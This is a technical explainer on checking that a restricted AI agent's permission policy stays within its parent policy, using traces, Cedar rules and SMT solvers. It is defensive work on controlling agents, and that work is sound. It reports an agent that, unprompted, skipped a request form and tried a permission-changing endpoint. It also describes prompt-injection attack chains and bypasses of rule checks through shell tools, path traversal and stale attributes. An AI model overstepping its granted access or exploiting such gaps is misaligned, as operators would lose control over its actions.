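# Verifying that a restricted AI agent policy stays within its parent policy

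## What it means for one policy to stay within another

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as answering a customer or changing a file, to pursue a goal. Organisations often deploy an agent under a narrower version of an existing policy. A company may cut down a list of permissions for a new task, one agent may hand part of its authority to another, or engineers may retrain or filter the model so that it does less. The original is the parent policy and the narrower version is the child policy. In each case, somebody claims containment, meaning that the parent allows everything the child allows.

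For some policies, comparing two lists is enough to show that the parent allows everything the child allows. But "everything the child allows" may mean single requests or whole sequences of requests, and "the child" may mean a written rule or a running program. A check that settles one of these readings may not settle the others.

### Agents, events and traces

The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) defines an agent as a system that uses a large language model (LLM) as a reasoning engine to select and sequence actions from a predefined set of tools. A tool is a function that other software offers to the model, such as reading a record, issuing a refund, or sending an email. To use one, the model writes a tool call, which contains the tool's name and its arguments. The surrounding software then runs the function and returns the result. Enforcement is possible because this software can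 also block the call.

An event is one recorded action, such as a tool call with its arguments, at the level of detail chosen for the check. A refund of $80 to customer 123 might be recorded as `refund(123, 80)`. A trace is a finite sequence of events in the order they happened, written between angle brackets. An agent that has not yet acted has the empty trace ⟨⟩. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) also include user messages, assistant messages and tool results in the trace. They treat the trace as the agent's whole observable behaviour, which excludes the model's internal reasoning.

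The level of detail in a recorded run limits what a checker can confirm. One run in their study has four calls: a database search, a read, a confirmation and a deletion. For their most general rules, they reduced the run to two events, an approval and a destructive action, and dropped the arguments. From that shorter trace, a checker can confirm that some approval came before the deletion, but not that the approval was for the thing the agent deleted.

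### Two senses of "policy"

In computer security, a policy is a rule about what is allowed. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, writes that a security policy defines which executions someone has judged unacceptable. *Agentao* (2026), which presents a software harness for running agents, gives a concrete version as a function that takes the proposed tool call, its arguments, the current state of the run and the active permission policy, and returns "allow", "prompt" or "deny".

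In machine learning, especially reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. It maps what the agent has seen so far to its next action, or to a probability for each possible next action. The notation π(e | h) denotes the probability that the agent performs event e after history h.

The parent and child policies are rules about what an agent is allowed to do, while the agent's conduct is what its decision rule produces when it runs. Conduct can easily differ from policy, since the agent may never try some things a permission rule allows and may try others it forbids. Editing a permission file doesn't change the model's decision rule, nor does retraining the model change the file. If the restriction consists only of retraining, there may be no written child policy, and then only a claim about conduct can be checked.

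### A support agent and its child

Suppose a company runs a customer-support agent, the parent. It may read tickets and payment records. It may refund up to $500 at a time and up to $1,000 per session (one continuous run). It may send email, but once it has read a payment record, it may not email anyone outside the company.

The company then sets up a child agent for customer 123. The child may refund that customer up to $100 at a time, read the customer's payment record, and email the customer, who is external. The child's terms include no session total and no rule about the order in which it reads and writes.

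A guard can apply the parent's $500 limit from the pending call alone, but it needs a record of the agent's earlier actions to apply the session total and the email rule. Kekatos and colleagues call the first kind of rule "action-local" and the second "history-dependent". Agent systems already combine the two. The policy engine in *AgentCap* (2026), a scheme for authorising tool calls as they occur, checks that the requested tool is in its catalog and that the session holds the required prerequisites and contains no forbidden combination.

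### Four claims that are easy to confuse

A policy's permission set is the set of single requests it allows, without regard to what came before. Write perm(P) and perm(C) for the permission sets of parent and child, and traces(P) and traces(C) for the sets of traces they allow. Someone who says that the child stays within the parent may then mean any of these:

- (a) The child's permission set lies within the parent's: perm(C) ⊆ perm(P).
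- (b) In a chain of delegation, every grant lies within the one before it: G₀ ⊇ G₁ ⊇ … ⊇ Gₙ.
- (c) Every trace the child policy allows is one the parent allows: traces(C) ⊆ traces(P). The name for this is trace refinement.
- (d) Every trace the agent actually produces is one the parent allows.

Claim (a) is true in the support example because the parent policy grants all three requests in some circumstances: an $80 refund to customer 123, a read of that customer's payment record and an email to that customer. When the lists are long and the conditions are complicated, people make this comparison with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be made true.

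Claim (b) concerns what Saltzer and Schroeder call propagation in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), where someone who has received access to an object authorises somebody else. Set containment is transitive, so if each grant in a chain lies within the one before it, the last lies within the first. Comparing only the first and last grants proves less, because an agent in the middle may have held a wider grant than its source could give, used it, and then passed on a narrow one. Claim (b) still covers only single requests, and it misses whatever claim (a) misses. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* lists communication between agents, delegated trust and emergent interactions as reasons why checking each agent separately is insufficient.

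**Two policies with the same permissions can allow different traces.** A permission set doesn't record which events have already happened. Schneider gives the example of a policy that forbids sending a message after reading a file. He draws it as an automaton, a machine with a few states and rules for moving between them. It starts in the state "no file read", where sending is allowed. Reading a file moves it to "file read", where sending is forbidden. Both operations are in the policy's permission set, since each is acceptable at some point. Suppose a child policy has the same two permissions but doesn't track earlier events. The permission sets are equal, so claim (a) holds, yet the child allows ⟨FileRead, Send⟩ and the parent rejects it at the second event. The support agent's email rule has the same structure, and its child can read customer 123's payment record and then email the customer.

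There is one case in which claim (a) is enough. If none of the parent's rules look at history, the parent allows every finite sequence of requests from its permission set. Write perm(P)* for the set of all such sequences. Then

traces(C) ⊆ perm(C)* ⊆ perm(P)* = traces(P),

and trace refinement follows from the comparison of permission sets. The final equality is the step that fails as soon as the parent has a rule like the session total. Going the other way is easier: claim (c) gives claim (a), provided the child's permission set lists only requests that occur in some trace the child allows.

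Kekatos and colleagues note that an instruction hidden in an email or web page can steer an agent into a series of calls that are individually ordinary but harmful together. A transfer may be dangerous because of where the payee's details came from, and a deletion because nobody approved it. They cite STAC, a collection of 483 recorded attack chains of this kind, with a reported success rate above 90 per cent. Because STAC covers attacks on agents and doesn't compare a child policy with its parent, this figure doesn't measure how often containment fails. It does suggest that a check confined to single requests misses much of what an attacker would try.

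**Why matching traces do not give good conduct.** Suppose somebody has proved claim (c). The argument for claim (d) then runs

conduct ⊆ traces(C) ⊆ traces(P),

and the proof supplies only the right-hand half. The left-hand half says that the agent does what the child policy allows and nothing else. A written policy cannot bring that about on its own. It takes an enforcement point, a component outside the agent that allows or blocks each action before it takes effect.

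In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, who builds enterprise AI products, describes his team's test of an assistant meant to file access requests. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the agent skipped the request form and tried the endpoint that changes permissions directly, although nobody had told it to or was attacking it. This is one practitioner's recollection, without logs or rates, but it is clear enough that the agent's decision rule allowed actions outside its narrow task. Vuppala recommends that the receiving application recognise the caller as the agent and refuse the write, whatever prompted the call.

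Saltzer and Schroeder stated the general requirement in 1975 as "complete mediation", which means that the system must check every access to every object for authority. If an agent has even one tool that bypasses the enforcement point, claim (d) fails, however good the proof of claim (c) is.

Claim (d) can also be true when claim (c) is false, if the child policy allows a forbidden trace that the agent happens never to produce. This gives weaker assurance, because it depends on the agent's decision rule and on hidden state, which is anything inside the agent that affects its later actions and that the checker cannot observe.

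### What a contained child inherits

Trace refinement is worth the trouble because a whole class of rules survives it. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a property as a set of executions, and a program has the property when all its executions lie within that set. A safety property is one whose every violation is visible after finitely many events. In their definition, if an execution σ lies outside the property S, there is some point i such that no continuation β of the first i steps can repair the damage:

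σ ∉ S ⇒ ∃i ∀β: σᵢβ ∉ S.

The support agent's limits are all of this kind. A refund that takes the session past $1,000 violates the limit as soon as it happens, and nothing the agent does afterwards changes that. Basin and colleagues (2012) place history-based access-control policies in the same class.

Schneider concludes that ruling out executions never breaks a safety property. If the child's traces lie within the parent's, every safety property of the parent's traces also holds for the child's, so there is no need to check those properties again.

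He also notes the limit case of a policy so strict that it permits no executions, which breaks no safety rule but does no work. Similarly, a child agent that may do nothing passes every containment check, so a passed check is no evidence that the child can do its job. Some security rules can also hold for a policy but fail for a narrower one. Whether an outsider can infer a secret from what the system does depends on the whole set of possible executions, and removing some of them can create a correlation that was not there before.

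### Where the ideas come from

The relation comes from work on how to write correct programs. Edsger Dijkstra and Niklaus Wirth proposed stepwise refinement, in which a programmer starts with a specification and makes it more concrete piece by piece until it becomes an efficient program. Ralph-Johan Back asked when such a step is correct, first in his doctoral thesis, *On the correctness of refinement steps in program development* (1978). *On the notion of correct refinement of programs* (Back, 1980) defines one program as a refinement of another when it satisfies every specification that the other satisfies. His example is a program that raises one whole number to the power of another. One refinement multiplies repeatedly, and a faster one halves the exponent whenever it is even. Back observes that the relation is transitive, so the final program in a chain of correct steps refines the first.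 Carroll Morgan and others developed this into a calculus that uses a single language for specifications and programs.

The idea of traces comes from Tony Hoare's *A Model for Communicating Sequential Processes* (1981), which models a process by the traces of its possible interactions with its environment. In the theory that grew from this, one process refines another when its traces are a subset of the other's. This agrees with Back's definition if a specification is a set of traces and a process satisfies it when all the process's traces are in that set. A child whose traces are a subset of the parent's then satisfies every specification the parent satisfies. Conversely, the parent's own set of traces is a specification the parent satisfies, so a child that satisfies all the parent's specifications can have only traces that the parent has.

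The reason for narrowing an agent's authority is the principle of least privilege, one of eight design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975. Under this principle, every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse.

Least privilege has been hard to apply to agents. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) observes that an agent typically has the same access to all its tool calls whether or not the task needs them. The difficulty arises partly because a language model can compute many different functions, so there is no single fixed program to write a list of permissions for, and partly because the person giving the task may know nothing about security. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI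 Agents* (2026) calls for least privilege at several levels: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool it selected, which arguments it may pass, how much data comes back to the model, and how much authority a sub-agent receives.

Least privilege and containment are different tests. If the child for customer 123 could refund $500 at a time, it would still be within the parent's limit on a single refund, but it would fail least privilege if the job never required a refund of more than $100.

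## Writing both policies down so that they can be compared

A containment check compares two written policies, and each may differ from the policy it stands for. Write P for the parent policy as somebody has written it down, and P′ for what the organisation really allows. Write C for the written child policy, and C′ for everything the deployed child can really do. The check establishes C ⊆ P, whereas the organisation wants to know whether C′ ⊆ P′. That follows if

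C′ ⊆ C ⊆ P ⊆ P′.

The written parent policy can safely be stricter than the real one, and the written child policy can safely be more permissive than the real one, because these errors can only cause false alarms. Neither must err in the opposite direction, because the check could then pass a child policy that permits something its parent forbids.

### Finding the parent policy

The parent policy is often spread across the agent's tool list, access rules, the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before any task) and company rules for staff. Sometimes the only evidence of the policy is what an earlier model did.

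A tool list is the easiest of these to formalise, because it already gives each tool's name and the type of each argument. On its own it is too permissive to serve as P, because it shows that a refund tool takes an amount but not which amounts are acceptable.

Access rules are already formal, but they don't always work. In *Reparo*, Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 228 GitHub repositories with policies in Cedar, OpenFGA or Rego, three languages for access rules. Between 40.6 and 55.7 per cent of the developers' own policies failed their language's validation tool. The intended rules were also scattered. The documentation for one bookshop application lets publishers view their own books but doesn't define "own". The schema, which lists what a policy may refer to, gives each book an owner, and the program code sets that owner to the publisher's username. A usable rule requires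 all three, and a comment elsewhere in the code makes an exception for one publisher and one book.

System prompts and company rules can be formalised only in part. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives four reasons why a rule may resist translation:

- It doesn't concern a particular action, such as a duty to exercise sound professional judgment.
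- It asks for a change and not a verdict, such as removing a Social Security number from a note before storing it.
- The policy language lacks the vocabulary, as with a ban on wire transfers at weekends and on bank holidays.
- The rule reaches beyond what the enforcement point can see, such as a daily cap across all of a customer's sessions.

Leaving a permission out of the written parent policy is safe because it makes the policy stricter, but leaving out a prohibition is unsafe because it makes the policy more permissive. If the language can't express weekends, a ban on weekend wire transfers can be written as a ban on all wire transfers, and a person can then resolve the false alarms. A duty to use good judgment has no such substitute, so it has to stay on a list of things the check doesn't cover.

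Past behaviour is the weakest source for a written policy. *Generation of Human Comprehensible Access Control Policies from Audit Logs* (2026) describes a method that derives access rules from logs and explains them in English. For policies of 8 to 22 rules, a second language model scored the English as 96 to 99.8 per cent faithful to the rules. That score doesn't show that anyone had approved the logged behaviour. An earlier model may have done things it shouldn't have, so rules derived from its log can be too permissive and are only a draft until a person approves them.

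### Choosing the events

Both policies have to refer to the same events, and each event needs every field that a rule in either policy uses. In the support example, an email event needs a recipient field because the child's rule refers to customer 123. It also needs a field for whether the recipient is outside the company, because the parent's email rule depends on that.

Dogwood extends Cedar with conditions on earlier calls. AWS released it as open source in 2026 (InfoQ, *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, 2026). A tool call can produce a request and a response, which Dogwood treats as separate events. In one of AWS's examples, a bank rule caps transfers at $50,000 in 12 hours. The English wording is ambiguous about whether a failed transfer counts toward the cap, but the Dogwood translation counts every attempt.

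Whether a rule counts attempts or only completed actions affects containment. Suppose the parent and child policies cap transfers at the same number, but the parent counts attempts and the child counts only completed transfers. After a few failed transfers, the parent's cap may be reached while the child's is not, so the child can allow a transfer that the parent forbids. Counting only completed actions therefore makes a cap looser, but it makes a required earlier step stricter, since requiring a successful identity check is stricter than requiring an attempted one.

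### Mapping the child's actions to the parent's events

The child may have tools that the parent's rules never mention. To compare them, the checker needs a mapping α that assigns to each child action a the set α(a) of parent events it may cause. Write E(a) for the events that the action can really cause. The mapping is sound if

E(a) ⊆ α(a) for every action a that the child may take.

The check on single requests is then α(a) ⊆ perm(P) for every a in perm(C). If the check passes and α(a) includes every effect of a, no action the restricted policy permits has an effect outside the parent's permission set. If α omits an effect, the check can pass even though the parent forbids that effect. Including effects that an action doesn't have can only cause false alarms.

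"Can cause" covers every argument, every system state and every side effect in other software, such as an automatic message sent when a ticket changes. When nobody knows a tool's code well enough to list everything it can cause, a cruder but still sound mapping assigns to the tool everything that its credentials and network access make possible.

**A report that sends email.** Suppose the child of the support agent receives a new tool, `export_report(q, r)`, which collects the tickets matching a query q and emails them to a recipient r. The parent has no tool of that name, so a comparison by name fails. The tempting repair is to add the name to the parent's list, after which the comparison passes whatever the tool does. The mapping looks at the effects instead:

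α(export_report(q, r)) = {read_ticket(t) : t matches q} ∪ {send_email(r)}.

The parent allows both kinds of event, so the tool passes.

Suppose a developer adds a column showing each customer's last payment. The mapping must then include read_payment(c) for every customer c in the report. The single-request check still passes, because the parent allows reading payment records. But the tool can now produce the sequence ⟨read_ticket(t), read_payment(c), send_email(r)⟩, which the parent forbids when r is outside the company. If the parent has rules about history, α(a) must therefore be a set of sequences. This set should include runs that stop halfway, because if the tool reads a payment record and crashes before sending anything, the parent's email rule already applies to the agent's next message.

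A shell tool, `run_shell(c)`, runs any command c on a computer. A command can read any file the account can read, start other programs, and perhaps find a stored password and call the payment service directly. Inspecting the command doesn't help much, because a short command can download and run a long program, and no checker can determine what an arbitrary program will do. A sound mapping for `run_shell` therefore has to include close to everything the account can reach.

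If the parent has no such access, containment correctly fails. If the parent has the same shell, containment holds but means little, because both agents can bypass the $500 refund limit in the tool rules by issuing refunds through the shell.

The solution is to give the child an interface narrower than a shell. AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* describes a system that runs scripts in a small language with no built-in access to the machine. Scripts can reach the machine only through listed operations, and the system checks each operation against a Cedar policy. The events are then the listed operations, so the checker can ignore the script's text.

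Even without a guard, narrower tools can reduce how often an agent breaks rules. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, report results from Hong and colleagues on an agent that works with medical records. On ordinary tasks, the agent broke a rule in 39 per cent of runs when it made raw web requests, and in 23 per cent when each kind of request had its own tool with typed arguments. On tasks designed to manipulate the agent, the rate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. These rates cover violations of 23 particular rules, so they don't measure containment, but the remaining violations show that typed tools still need rules about their arguments.

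### Paths, names and changing values

A policy compares text, so it can let a tool act on an object that the policy was meant to exclude. AWS notes that Cedar has no regular expressions and matches text only with a `*` wildcard. A Cedar rule that allows `/reports/*` would match `/reports/../payroll/may.csv`, but `..` means "go up one folder", so the file is in `/payroll`.

Normalisation converts each argument to one standard form before any rule is applied. For file paths, this means resolving `..`, following links and expanding shortcuts. How to treat letter case depends on the system, since `Payroll` and `payroll` are usually one file on Windows and two on Linux. Email aliases also need to be expanded, because an alias inside the company may forward to somebody outside it.

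Two names should have the same normal form exactly when the tool treats them as the same object. If the normaliser misses an alias, a rule that forbids one name does not block the other. Allow lists are safer because the same mistake only causes them to refuse a legitimate request. If the normaliser merges two different objects, permission for one becomes permission for both. The tool should receive the normalised value instead of the original text, which it may resolve differently.

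Both policies must also use the same units. Suppose the parent's limit is written as 50,000 in cents, which is $500, and the child's as 10,000 in dollars. A solver that compares only the numbers will pass the child, because 10,000 is less than 50,000, even though the child's limit is twenty times the parent's.

Some attributes can change between the check and the action. For example, a child may have permission to email "the address on file for customer 123". If somebody edits the customer's record after the guard has looked up the address and approved the call, a tool that looks up the address again will send the message to an address the guard didn't approve. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. The guard can avoid it by passing the tool the exact address it approved, or a version number for the record so that the tool rejects the call if the record has changed.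 The risk is greatest when the child can edit the attribute itself, because it can then widen its own permission.

When comparing the written policies, the checker can treat such an attribute as unknown and prove containment for every value it might take. That proof assumes that both policies read the same value at the same moment, so it doesn't hold if one of them uses an old copy. In an example from AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, a customer's tier comes from a signed token, which the language model can't alter. But the token records the tier at the time of signing, so a customer who has since lost "Platinum" status may still be treated as "Platinum" until the token expires.

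### Translating plain language into rules

AgentCore is a service from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, for running agents. Its gateway checks tool calls against Cedar rules, which customers can write in English. This feature became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

The translation runs in a loop. A language model drafts the rules in Cedar. The service derives a schema from the tool descriptions, and Cedar's validator checks the draft against it to confirm that every tool and argument exists. An SMT-based analysis then looks for rules that grant everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions. Any errors are used to correct the draft. AWS writes that the loop significantly improves accuracy but gives no figures.

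A newer version produces Dogwood. It splits the document into single rules, sets aside those Dogwood can't express, translates the rest and validates the result. This order matters because a model asked to translate a rule that Dogwood can't express may produce one that passes validation but enforces something else. The user receives each translated rule next to its English sentence, and AWS warns that validation does not confirm that a rule means what its author intended.

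The English wording matters a lot because it can leave a rule ambiguous. For example, "No more than three transfers per hour" leaves unclear whether the limit applies to the caller or to the account. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* advises against conditions such as "when the amount is reasonable", and against "A or B and C" without brackets. A person drafting a parent policy by hand has to resolve the same ambiguities.

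### How accurate model-written policies are

Measured accuracy ranges from under a third to nearly perfect, partly because researchers define a correct policy differently.

Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, gave frontier models one attempt at each of 375 scenarios. GPT-6 Astra wrote valid Cedar 97.9 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 5 every time, but only 33.6 and 30.7 per cent of their policies, respectively, were fully correct. A fully correct policy passed every check in a plan that set both what the policy must allow and the most it may allow. The two models passed roughly 70 per cent of the individual checks.

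Under one requirement from Zhou and colleagues, finance managers may issue payments only during business hours. The invoice must also be approved, unless the manager is on the company network. A draft that makes the network exception a separate permission is valid Cedar, but it allows managers on that network to issue payments at night.

The plans in *RAISE* came from another model-based system, so some may be wrong. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) tested that system on 200 cases with reference policies that a program had compiled from structured specifications. A language model wrote the English version of each case, so the wording is probably clearer than in real company documents. Direct generation matched the reference exactly in 66 per cent of cases, and *AutoCedar* did so in 89 per cent with the same model. In *AutoCedar*, a reviewer, who may be a person or a model,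 first approves each requirement as a small formal condition. The system then checks the finished policy against those conditions.

Of the 197 policies it completed, 19 differed from the reference despite passing every check, because the approved conditions were wrong. Seventeen of those 19 allowed requests that the reference denied. If such a policy were used as the written parent, a child policy that wrongly allowed the same requests could pass the comparison.

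Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, translated 372 English statements into Rego. A single prompt produced a policy that passed all the tests for 15.3 per cent of the statements, and a pipeline with separate extraction and checking steps did so for 50.3 per cent. Most of the gap arose because the single prompt produced code for only 77 statements. On those 77, the single prompt succeeded for 74.0 per cent and the pipeline for 90.9 per cent.

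Many of the reported errors make a policy too permissive. For example, the model drops "for their team" or changes "the assigned nurse" to any nurse. With the single prompt, it omitted the ownership condition from three of the five policies that needed one. It may also turn a prohibition into a default denial, which has no effect once another rule allows the action.

Other results depend on the policy language and the wording of the request. Mostofa and colleagues had models write policies from the code and documentation of their 228 repositories. The policies gave the expected answer on 98.2 to 99.6 per cent of test requests in OpenFGA, 82.0 to 86.5 per cent in Cedar, and 76.3 to 80.2 per cent in Rego. *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)* (2026) covers help-desk requests for policy changes. Accuracy there ranged from 24.2 to 96.9 per cent depending on the model, and was lower for abstract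 wording.

Mondl and colleagues translated an 88-rule policy for the medical-records agent. Hong and colleagues had covered 23 of those rules, which they coded by hand. In one set of ordinary tasks, the Cedar rules produced by the translation blocked all 89 runs that tried to write to a record. A policy that banned all writing would also have blocked them, so this result doesn't show that the translation was faithful.

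These numbers are too low and vary too much between tests for anyone to use a model's translation as the parent policy without further checks.

### Catching a bad translation

A solver can find a rule that always allows, such as AWS's example of a discount rule that applies when the order quantity is at least 100 or below 100. It can also find a rule that never applies, such as one requiring a customer's tier to be both "Gold" and "Platinum", where the author meant "or". One rule can also stop another from having any effect. If one rule permits refunds under $100 to Gold customers and another forbids them refunds under $500, the first does nothing, because in Cedar a prohibition overrides a permission.

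*AutoCedar* similarly tests that each condition allows some, but not all, of the requests in its scope. None of these tests will detect a wrong number in a rule.

To catch mistakes in how a policy was written down, the checker needs example requests with known answers, especially at the boundaries. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* states a requirement that refunds be "limited to $500 or less" and then gives a rule with `amount <500`. A test request for exactly $500, with the expected answer "allow", would reveal the error. In a written parent policy, this error is harmless for containment because it makes the parent stricter. Writing "at most" where the author meant "less than" is dangerous because it makes the parent looser than intended.

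The examples should come from someone who hasn't seen the translation. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy generated their tests from the same extracted components as their rules, so a misread sentence can produce both a wrong rule and a test which that rule passes. Mostofa and colleagues used a different model to write the tests, but both models read the same files and could make the same mistake. Human reviewers checked 390 of those tests and confirmed between 91.5 and 96.9 per cent as correct. *ToolGuardian* (2026) recommends independently written scenarios, together with tests that exercise every rule and mutation tests. In a mutation test, someone deliberately introduces an error into a rule, for instance by changing `<` to `<=`, and adds more examples if none of the existing ones fails.

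*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) adds a check on meaning. The system translates each formal rule back into English, and a separate model call compares the result with the original sentence. Rules that don't match go to a person. This can catch a dropped condition that validation would miss, although the comparison also relies on a model.

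An error in the vocabulary is harder to catch, because every later check uses the same vocabulary. In an example from Vatsa and colleagues, band members may download their own album. If the schema gives each user only a role called "band member", a member of any band can download it, and no later check will catch the mistake. Somebody has to review the schema before anyone writes the rules.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes three possible approaches: showing users a readable version of the permissions to approve, preparing approved templates for common tasks, and giving natural-language permissions a formal meaning. None yet comes with a guarantee. Until one does, the most useful examples for a written parent policy are requests it should refuse, because if it wrongly allows one, a child policy that also allows that request can pass the check.

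## Comparing two permission sets with a solver

Once both policies are in writing and refer to the same events, a program can compare their permission sets. The child's set lies within the parent's exactly when no request r satisfies

child allows r ∧ parent forbids r.

Here the parent policy "forbids" every request it doesn't allow, including requests its rules don't mention. Any request that the restricted policy allows and the parent forbids is a counterexample, and one is enough to disprove containment.

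Trying every request is impossible because, in Cedar, a single whole-number field has 2⁶⁴ possible values and a text field can hold any string. An SMT solver instead works on a formula that describes all the requests at once. This method covers only rules that depend on a single request, so it leaves out the support agent's session total and email rule.

### How the comparison runs

Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, presents a framework for building such comparisons for Cedar. A comparison has four steps:

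1. The tool takes both policies and the schema. It picks one combination of user type, action and object type that the schema allows, such as a support agent refunding a customer, and treats the customer, the amount and every other detail as an unknown.
2. It compiles each policy into a formula over these unknowns. The formula is true exactly when the policy allows the request.
3. It joins the child's formula to the negation of the parent's and gives the result to the solver.
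4. The solver either finds values that make the whole formula true or establishes that there are none. If it finds values, the tool turns them into a concrete request, together with the stored data that the policies would consult. If there are none, containment holds for that combination.

The tool repeats this for every combination in the schema, and the child stays within the parent only if all of them pass.

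One part of the solver chooses which conditions joined by "and", "or" and "not" should be true. Other parts, each built for one kind of data such as numbers or strings, check whether those conditions can be true together. If they can't, the solver rules out that choice and tries another until it succeeds or has no choices left.

The formula must also include some facts about the data. Cedar lets one group belong to another, such as a team within a larger team, but no group may belong to itself, even indirectly. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a condition that requires team A to be in team B and team B to be in team A. No real data can meet this condition, but if the formula omitted the rule against circular membership, the solver would return such a pair of teams as a counterexample. Stating the rule for every possible group can leave the solver unable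 to answer, so the compiler states it only for the finitely many groups and objects that the policies can reach.

### Permit and forbid rules

A Cedar policy consists of permit rules and forbid rules. It allows a request if at least one permit rule matches and no forbid rule does. If nothing matches, it denies the request. With permit rules p₁ to pₘ and forbid rules f₁ to fₙ, the formula for a policy is

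allow = (p₁ ∨ … ∨ pₘ) ∧ ¬(f₁ ∨ … ∨ fₙ).

Deleting a permit rule therefore never widens a policy, but deleting a forbid rule can, so an engineer who makes a child policy by deleting lines from its parent can end up with one that allows more than the parent does.

Suppose the support agent's parent policy also forbids refunds to any customer under fraud review. The child policy omits this rule because customer 123 isn't under review. The solver treats the customer's review status as unknown, so it can find a counterexample in which customer 123 gets an $80 refund while under review. The child policy allows this refund and the parent forbids it, even though the child's dollar limit is much lower.

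Adding a forbid rule can remove more access than the author intended. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes a photo-sharing application where users may view their own photos and any public image file. A developer splits the policy into three rules, one of which forbids access to private files. The tool reports that the new version, which looks equivalent, is less permissive because owners can no longer see their own private photos. The new version would still pass the containment check as a child of the original policy.

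### The support agent's refund limit

In Cedar, the refund rules of the support agent and its child look roughly like this, with amounts in whole dollars:

```
// Parent
permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.amount <= 500 };

// Child
permit (principal, action == Action::"refund",
        resource == Customer::"123")
when { context.amount <= 100 };
```

The principal is whoever makes the request, the resource is the customer, and the context holds the other details. Write a for the action, c for the customer and x for the amount. The question for the solver is whether any values satisfy

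(a = refund ∧ c = 123 ∧ x ≤ 100) ∧ ¬(a = refund ∧ x ≤ 500).

Negating the second bracket gives a ≠ refund or x > 500. The first condition contradicts a = refund, and the second contradicts x ≤ 100. No values of a and x satisfy the formula, so the child's refund rule stays within the parent's.

Now suppose that somebody typed the child's limit as $1,000 instead of $100:

(a = refund ∧ c = 123 ∧ x ≤ 1000) ∧ ¬(a = refund ∧ x ≤ 500).

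The amount can now be both at most $1,000 and more than $500, so the solver might return a refund of $750 to customer 123. This shows that the child exceeds the parent, but an engineer still has to work out which of the two limits is wrong.

Sample tests could easily miss the mistake. Even with the wrong limit, the child policy passes tests that it allows refunds of $80 and $100 to customer 123 and refuses one to customer 456. Only a test that expects a refusal for customer 123 at an amount between $101 and $1,000 would catch the mistake.

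The solver catches this typo only because $1,000 is above the parent's limit. A limit mistyped as $400 would pass, because the containment check doesn't test for least privilege. Both rules also allow a refund of −$50, because Cedar's integers can be negative. The comparison doesn't report that either, because it finds only requests that the child allows and the parent denies.

### Four possible results

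Running the test in both directions gives more information. The second query asks whether the parent allows any request that the child forbids. Together, the two answers give four results, which tools usually report under these names:

| Does the child allow something the parent forbids? | Does the parent allow something the child forbids? | Child compared with parent | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
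| No | No | Equivalent | Holds |
| No | Yes | Less permissive | Holds |
| Yes | No | More permissive | Fails |
| Yes | Yes | Incomparable | Fails |

The correct child for customer 123 is less permissive than its parent. The mistyped child is incomparable with the parent, because it allows a $750 refund to customer 123 but not an $80 refund to customer 456. A check that flags only "more permissive" children would therefore miss the error. Most faulty child policies are probably incomparable too, since someone writing a narrower policy usually removes some permissions.

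"Equivalent" also deserves a second look. The child has passed, but whatever was meant to restrict it has had no effect on single requests.

A tool may also fail to reach an answer. Zelkova, AWS's earlier tool for its cloud policies, returns "unknown" if the solver runs out of time or the policy contains something the tool can't handle. A containment check has to treat "unknown" as a failure.

### From Zelkova to Cedar Analysis

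In *Automated Verification of Access Control Policies Using a SAT Solver* (2008), Hughes and Bultan compared policies written in XACML, a standard language for access rules. A SAT solver works only with true-or-false variables, so they limited the range of numbers and strings. Their tool could miss an error that appeared only outside that range. They also replaced some complicated functions with true-or-false unknowns, which could produce false alarms.

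Zelkova instead used SMT solvers, which can reason about strings and numbers without such a limit. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues described it in 2018 in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*. Zelkova's basic operation is the containment test, which decides whether one policy is "less-or-equally-permissive" than another.

In their example, the first policy for a course folder lets students read the exam and lets teaching assistants read the exam and the answers. The second lets everyone read everything in the folder, except that students may not read the answers. Zelkova confirms that the first policy lies within the second. But the second also lets anyone on the internet read the rest of the folder, which might include a class list. The first policy would pass as a child of the second, even though the second is too permissive to use as a parent.

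Zelkova can also check one rule at a time, without a complete parent policy. To check that files can be read only from the university's network, Backes and colleagues write a parent that permits reading from that network and permits every other action from anywhere. Any counterexample must then be a read from outside the network. Likewise, to check only the support agent's $500 limit, someone could write a parent that permits refunds up to $500 and all actions other than refunds.

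The solver can also find gaps that are hard to see in a policy's text. In one example, two policies for a message queue seem to accept messages only from one named source. One of them uses a condition that means "if the request names a source, it must be this one". A request that names no source meets that condition, so anybody can send messages to the queue. Zelkova correctly marks this policy, but not the other, as open to the world.

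Wildcards make the general problem of comparing policies PSPACE-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. Two standard solvers could not determine whether any string matches `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`, although none does, because every string that matches the first pattern also matches the second. AWS built an extension for such cases. Hard cases are rare in practice. Backes and colleagues measured one million randomly selected questions and found that Zelkova answered 99 per cent of them within 160 milliseconds.

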